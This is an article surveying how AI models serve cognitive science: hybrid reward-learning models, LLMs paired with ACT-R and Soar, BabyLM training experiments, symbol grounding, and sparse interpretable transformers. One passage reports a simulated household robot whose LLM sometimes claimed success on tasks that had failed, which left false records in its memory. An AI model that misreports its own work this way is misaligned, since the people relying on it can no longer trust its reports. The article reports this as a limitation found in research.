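An opaque model can also help researchers rule out ways of improving a theory. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected 617,871 choices from 862 people playing a game with four options. A recurrent network predicted 68.3% of new participants' choices, while the best standard learning model predicted 60.6%. The researchers then kept the standard model's structure but replaced its equations with small networks that could learn equations of almost any shape. This hybrid predicted only 60.8%. Changing the equations is therefore unlikely to help, because the standard model's structure leaves out something that people remember. The researchers' successful models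 had richer memories of past events.

### Can the black box lead researchers astray?

Regret minimisation treats whatever the black box predicts as worth explaining. Centaur can predict some choices from key presses alone, so a researcher who uses it to improve a theory of planning might add a habit of pressing the same key twice to the theory. The comparison also stops being useful once the simple model predicts as well as the black box. The blend of heuristics scored slightly better than Centaur, so Centaur could no longer help identify what the blend was missing.

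Another problem is that the models may already have been trained on relevant data or theories. Binz and colleagues tested their blend on people Centaur had not seen, but Centaur had trained on other people in the same experiment. It may therefore have learned how people respond to those particular products, which is less informative about how they choose in general. The LLMs that propose theories were also trained on a great deal of psychology. The blend resembles work from 2018 on models that lie between take-the-best and weighted sums, and that work may have been in the training data of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. A rediscovered theory can still be correct, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find new ones. *Toward an automated science of the mind* notes that LLM searches inherit biases from their training text, whereas methods that search directly for equations rely more on the data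 but can express fewer ideas. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*.

Different searches can also produce different theories of the same data. Kasenberg and colleagues ran their search three times for each dataset, then combined the most useful ideas by hand. Only two of the programs for the human task contained a rule that choosing another key once erases the tendency to repeat a long run of choices. That rule led to a correct prediction about the data, but another run might not have found it. The researchers say that people should treat the programs as candidate hypotheses, which may not correspond to what the brain does.

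### Have new experiments confirmed any of these theories?

The Moral Machine work still provides the best evidence from new experiments. Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions based on three patterns they had found through regret minimisation, and recruited 2,086 people to test them.

The first prediction was that people give criminals less of the protection they give other humans. When participants had to choose between saving a person and a dog, they saved criminals significantly less often than adult men, old men or homeless men in all 18 comparisons. The second prediction was that people would be less willing to save the side with a child crossing illegally when an adult was added to both sides, as if they excused a child alone but not a child with an adult. Three of the four expected differences appeared, and there was no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where none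 was expected.

The third prediction was about pedestrians crossing where there was no signal, so it was unclear whether they were crossing legally. Participants gave the benefit of the doubt to the people they generally preferred to save, such as athletes, but not to those they valued less, such as large people. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

These experiments show that the method can find real patterns that its users had not thought of. But other procedures could produce the same patterns, so the experiments do not establish that people make moral decisions by adding up points. The new dilemmas were also very similar to the old ones.

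The other theories have weaker support because Binz and colleagues, Ji-An and colleagues and Kasenberg and colleagues all relied on existing data. Still, a readable theory makes it clear what to test next. In the monkey task, for example, the usual model adds a bonus for novelty to an option's expected reward, whereas the discovered programs track novelty and reward separately. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that if the programs are right, the two quantities should have distinct signals in the brain, and disrupting one should change some parts of the monkeys' behaviour but not others.

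## Can constraints on design and training make a model better grounded?

Researchers can constrain a model while they build it so that less of it is obscure to begin with, instead of trying to explain a finished LLM. They often call the result "grounded", which can mean two things. Theoretical grounding ties the parts of a model to constructs and constraints from a theory of cognition, such as a memory that fades at a known rate. Perceptual grounding ties a model's representations to sensory input or action as well as text.

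A model can have theoretical grounding without being connected to the world through senses and actions, or the reverse. Each number in the two-equation slot machine model stands for something in the volunteer, but the model can't sense or act on the physical world. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, but its layers don't correspond to anything in a theory of the mind. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) had to search such a model's activations for facts about the scene to connect it to a cognitive architecture, because the camera and robot arm had not made the network any easier to interpret.

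### What ACT-R and Soar specify

Cognitive architectures are the most developed form of theoretical grounding. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. ACT-R stores facts as small records called chunks and skills as rules with a condition and an action. The rules have access to only a few buffers, which hold information such as the current goal and the fact the model has just recalled. To count from 3 to 4, one rule retrieves the number after 3 from memory, and another copies it into the goal. Soar has a single working memory. Its rules propose operators, which are possible next steps, and if the rules don't settle which operator to use, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse.

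ACT-R also has equations for how memory behaves. Leaving out noise and the effects of context, the activation of a chunk is

activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

where each t is the number of seconds since the model last used the chunk, the time before that, and so on. A digit that the model saw once, 4 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.5) = −0.69. After 100 seconds this has fallen to ln(0.1) = −2.30, and the model recalls the digit more slowly and less reliably. Centaur's recall of 256 digits broke no rule of its design, whereas an ACT-R model that remembered so many without rehearsal would be breaking one of its own.

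### Where does the LLM go?

Researchers who combine an LLM with a cognitive architecture have to decide how much of the thinking the LLM will do, and it need not do any. Ganeriwala and colleagues used ChatGPT only to translate the code of a simple counting model between ACT-R and Soar, with six attempts in each direction. The first drafts had syntax error rates of 67% and 72%, but after two or three rounds of correction by experts, all the translations ran and counted properly. The finished model is ordinary, readable code, so ChatGPT's opacity hardly matters. However, the method requires expert labour, and counting is among the simplest tasks they could have chosen.

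Other systems keep using the LLM while they run. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar agent that uses an LLM to turn sentences into symbols, supply common-sense knowledge and turn symbols back into sentences. A record of the agent's decisions would show that it took a mug to the kitchen because the LLM had supplied the fact that mugs belong there, but not why the LLM supplied that fact. Some designers save the LLM's answers in a separate store before the agent uses them, which at least lets a person check them.

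At the other extreme, the LLM does nearly everything. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built a simulated household robot whose working memory is the LLM's prompt plus a scratchpad. Its episodic memory is a searchable database of reports that the LLM writes after each task. The names of these memories come from psychology, but the design has no forgetting rule like ACT-R's. A program reads the positions of objects from the simulator and passes them to the LLM as text, so the robot does not see the room. The LLM sometimes reported success when the task had failed, and since its reports go into episodic memory, the robot could later retrieve a record of something that never happened.

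Combining an LLM with a cognitive architecture such as ACT-R makes some things visible, such as which memory the system consulted and when. This structure counts for half the score on the Minimal Cognitive Grid. But the architecture's theory constrains only the parts that the LLM cannot bypass. If the prompt contains the whole list of digits, the LLM can copy them out no matter how far their activation has fallen in ACT-R's memory. Each added component is also another possible cause of the result, as is the harness around any agent.

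### Do the named modules exist?

It is easy to call a piece of software "episodic memory" or a "theory-of-mind engine". In *The Testability Gap* (November 2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues published a census of 59 LLM systems described as cognitive architectures. They took the most popular Python projects of this kind on GitHub and fixed their method before downloading any of them. For each project, they listed the Python files that its main documentation mentioned and checked whether those files existed.

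| Files mentioned in the documentation | Projects |
|---|---|
| None | 13 (22%) |
| One or more, all of which exist | 21 (36%) |
| One or more that do not exist | 25 (42%) |

In the last group, the median project lacked 8% of the files it mentioned, and the worst lacked 79.5%. Of the 186 missing files, 159 had never existed in the project's public history, so few were missing because programmers had deleted or renamed them without updating the documentation. Projects that used more cognitive vocabulary were no more likely to have missing files, and popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Only one of the 59 projects came with tests that could falsify its claims about cognition.

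Chen and colleagues conclude that many modules were announced but never built. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because some of the missing files were scripts for users to run rather than cognitive components. Their selection rules also did not require projects to use an LLM. Five older architectures, including ACT-R and Soar, had no missing files, but with so few of them, the difference from the other projects was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

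In another respect the census was lenient, since a file can exist and do nothing useful. A companion study found a system in which 18 of 25 named modules computed values that never reached the output. A psychologist could test whether a module matters by disabling it and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. This takes more work than reading the documentation but is much easier than finding a circuit in an LLM.

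### Letting a program do the reasoning

An LLM can also translate a problem into an explicit program and leave the reasoning to that program. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people similarly handle a new situation by picking out the few considerations that seem relevant, building a small mental model from them, and reasoning within it.

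Suppose Alex beats Billy at tug-of-war. A simple program might encode the assumptions that each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, that a strong player always beats a weak one, and that evenly matched players each win half the time. To estimate the probability that Alex is strong, a computer can use rejection sampling, which means running the program 1,000 times with randomly chosen strengths and discarding the roughly 500 runs in which Alex loses. Alex is strong in about 375 of the remaining 500, so the answer is 75%. Anyone can read the assumptions and check that the answer follows from them.

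In Wong and colleagues' system, an LLM (the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) reads a story about a sporting event and writes the program. It first turns the results and questions into code, then lists other relevant facts and how they depend on one another, and finally writes the full model. The researchers compared the system's answers with people's judgements about how strong the athletes were, how much effort they made and who would win the next match. They also had the same LLM answer the questions by itself, with and without written reasoning.

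Across three experiments, the programs matched people's judgements better than the LLM alone did. The advantage was largest in the third, where the stories included remarks that other volunteers had made up, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink. Hand-written models cannot handle such remarks because their writers did not plan for them. The LLM alone tended to overreact to surprises, sometimes concluding from a single upset that the slower athlete was actually faster. But in one of the three sports, a biathlon, the two approaches matched people's judgements about equally well. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they should compare the programs with newer reasoning models.

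This method makes the inference transparent, but not the choice of what to reason about. In one program, an energy drink multiplied an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. A psychologist can read that number, change it to 1.1 and see what difference it makes, but can't find out why the LLM wrote 1.3. The translation can also go wrong, as when some programs failed to carry a shoulder injury over into later matches until the researchers gave the LLM extra functions for reasoning about time. Rejection sampling is also slow, and the approach suits only problems that a person or an LLM can write as a program.

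### Choosing what the model reads

Researchers who want to know what a learner can get from language need to control the text it learns from. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites teams to train language models on amounts of text closer to what children encounter. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), its two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words, whereas commercial LLMs typically learn from trillions. The larger corpus includes conversations with children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes this corpus as roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12.

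This training only loosely imitates childhood. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that teams may train on the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like, but no child hears every conversation ten times. The main benefit for psychologists is that these models are small enough to train repeatedly with different texts. Shah and colleagues point out that a model may improve in the same order as children for quite different reasons, so they recommend changing the training and checking whether the model's development changes as a theory predicts.

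One such experiment concerns sentences like "She can't ride a bicycle, let alone a unicycle." The phrase "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in the 100-million-word corpus, but it follows strict rules. It normally needs a negative such as "can't", and it can't join two complete clauses. It also means that the second thing is further along some scale than the first. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, trained models on the full corpus and on versions with certain sentences removed.

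They tested whether each model treated breaking a rule as worse with "let alone" than with "and". To test meaning, they used sentences such as one about two crates of different colours that someone could not lift, and checked whether the model expected the second crate to be heavier. A model had to be right with the colours in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Sentences removed from training | Needs a negative | Cannot join full clauses | Meaning |
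|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 88.1% | 4.9% |
| Those with "let alone" or three similar phrases | 91.9% | 97.6% | 9.3% |
| Those, plus comparisons using "more than" or "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 11.2% |
| All those containing "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The models learned the grammatical rules almost as well without ever seeing the phrase, but they never learned what it means. Their scores for meaning are so far below 25% that they may have been following the colour words, which would make them right in one order and wrong in the other.

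Nobody knows how these networks represent "let alone", but we don't need to know that to conclude that they can learn its grammar from other sentences. The networks had the same design and differed only in their training text and random starting points, so any large and consistent difference in their results probably comes from the text. No one could run this experiment on a child. The last row of the table is harder to interpret, since a network that has never seen the word "let" may fail only because the test sentences contain an unknown word.

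Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied the method to the grammar at the centre of Chomsky's argument. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. Children learn this rule although they rarely hear sentences that show it directly. For this rule and several others, the researchers made two sets of training texts with equal numbers of sentences, one with direct examples and one without. After training on 50 million words, networks of the kind used in LLMs averaged 67% with the direct examples and 69% without them. Guessing would score 50%.

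Direct examples therefore made little difference overall. But on questions like the one about the dog, the networks scored only 54% with or without them, so they had hardly learned the rule that children master by about the age of five. The networks also did better on the rule for "wanna" after direct examples of other rules were removed. Yang and colleagues suspect that removing so many other questions made "wanna" relatively more common. Deleting sentences always changes the proportions of what is left, so researchers can't be sure they have changed only one thing.

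Yang and colleagues also tried building in constraints from theories of learning. One made the network focus on recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited working memory. The constraints improved the networks' overall grammar but did not consistently help with these rules. Evidence from invented words is also less encouraging, since models in an experiment described in *Under the Influence* (2026) learned how to use a new word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

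### Can a model know what words refer to?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad argued that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to recognise and deal with things in the world, and that the rest can then build on those. LLMs learn from far more text than a dictionary contains, but in *Language writ large* (2025) Harnad accepts that they lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they do so well partly because language contains helpful constraints at that scale.

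To find what language leaves out, Xu and colleagues asked LLMs to rate words on scales that people had already used (*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, 2023; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). One set of human ratings covers 5,553 words on nine scales, including how pleasant the thing is. The other covers 39,707 words on 11 scales, such as how strongly people experience the thing by smell or by using their feet. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales that have little to do with the body, less close on sensory scales and least close on action scales. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual scales.

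This is good evidence that text alone leaves something out, but ratings are an indirect measure of grounding. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which fine-tuning an LLM on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance, though the model still had no senses or body. Lin also describes a study in which GPT-4's ratings of sensorimotor associations agreed with people's about as well as individual people agreed with one another. A model can therefore learn what people report about their experience without having that experience, and the result depends on how researchers ask for the ratings.

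An LLM's lack of senses is useful for some purposes. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on work by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest using LLMs to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their bodies. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding does not automatically disqualify an LLM as a model of the mind. Psychologists need to find out whether grounded and ungrounded models make different predictions, and then which predictions better match how people behave.

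In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues tested what a network can learn from one child's experience. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match what the camera recorded with what people were saying at that moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. A network trained on shuffled data, in which the words no longer went with the scenes, did little better than guessing.

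The shuffled version shows that the network learned from the pairing of words and scenes, so its words are connected to something outside language. Training on what a real child saw and heard also reduces link uncertainty. But nobody can tell from the network's parameters how it recognises a ball, and it learned from a recording, so it couldn't reach for anything. Collecting such data is slow, and 61 hours is only a small part of a child's waking life. Yang and colleagues note that blind children learn to speak, so sight isn't essential for language.

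### Networks with most of their weights at zero

None of these methods makes a trained network easier to interpret. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

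The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted only the units in a circuit, the rest of the network could no longer do the task well.

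Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply nested the list is by averaging over all the tokens so far, counting 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. In simplified form, a nested list with two opening brackets among 8 tokens gives 2/8 = 0.25, and an ordinary list of the same length with one gives 1/8 = 0.125. If the threshold is 0.15, the network closes both correctly. But a nested list with 20 tokens gives only 2/20 = 0.10, so the network should wrongly close it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it, both in the sparse network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. Psychologists want a readable model to help them predict specific mistakes like this, which they would not otherwise have thought to look for.

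Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the best LLMs. Even in these small networks, a researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely, and some units still had more than one role. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

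Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse network alongside the ordinary one, with a translation between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse network's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call this result preliminary.

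A readable circuit has theoretical grounding only if someone connects it to a theory of how people think, and a circuit for Python brackets has no perceptual grounding. But psychologists rarely need a model as capable as the best LLMs, and a model that learns from 100 million words is small enough that training it might be practical even if it took much more computation. Researchers could train a sparse network on the BabyLM text and try to trace how it learns the grammar of "let alone" from sentences that do not contain the phrase.
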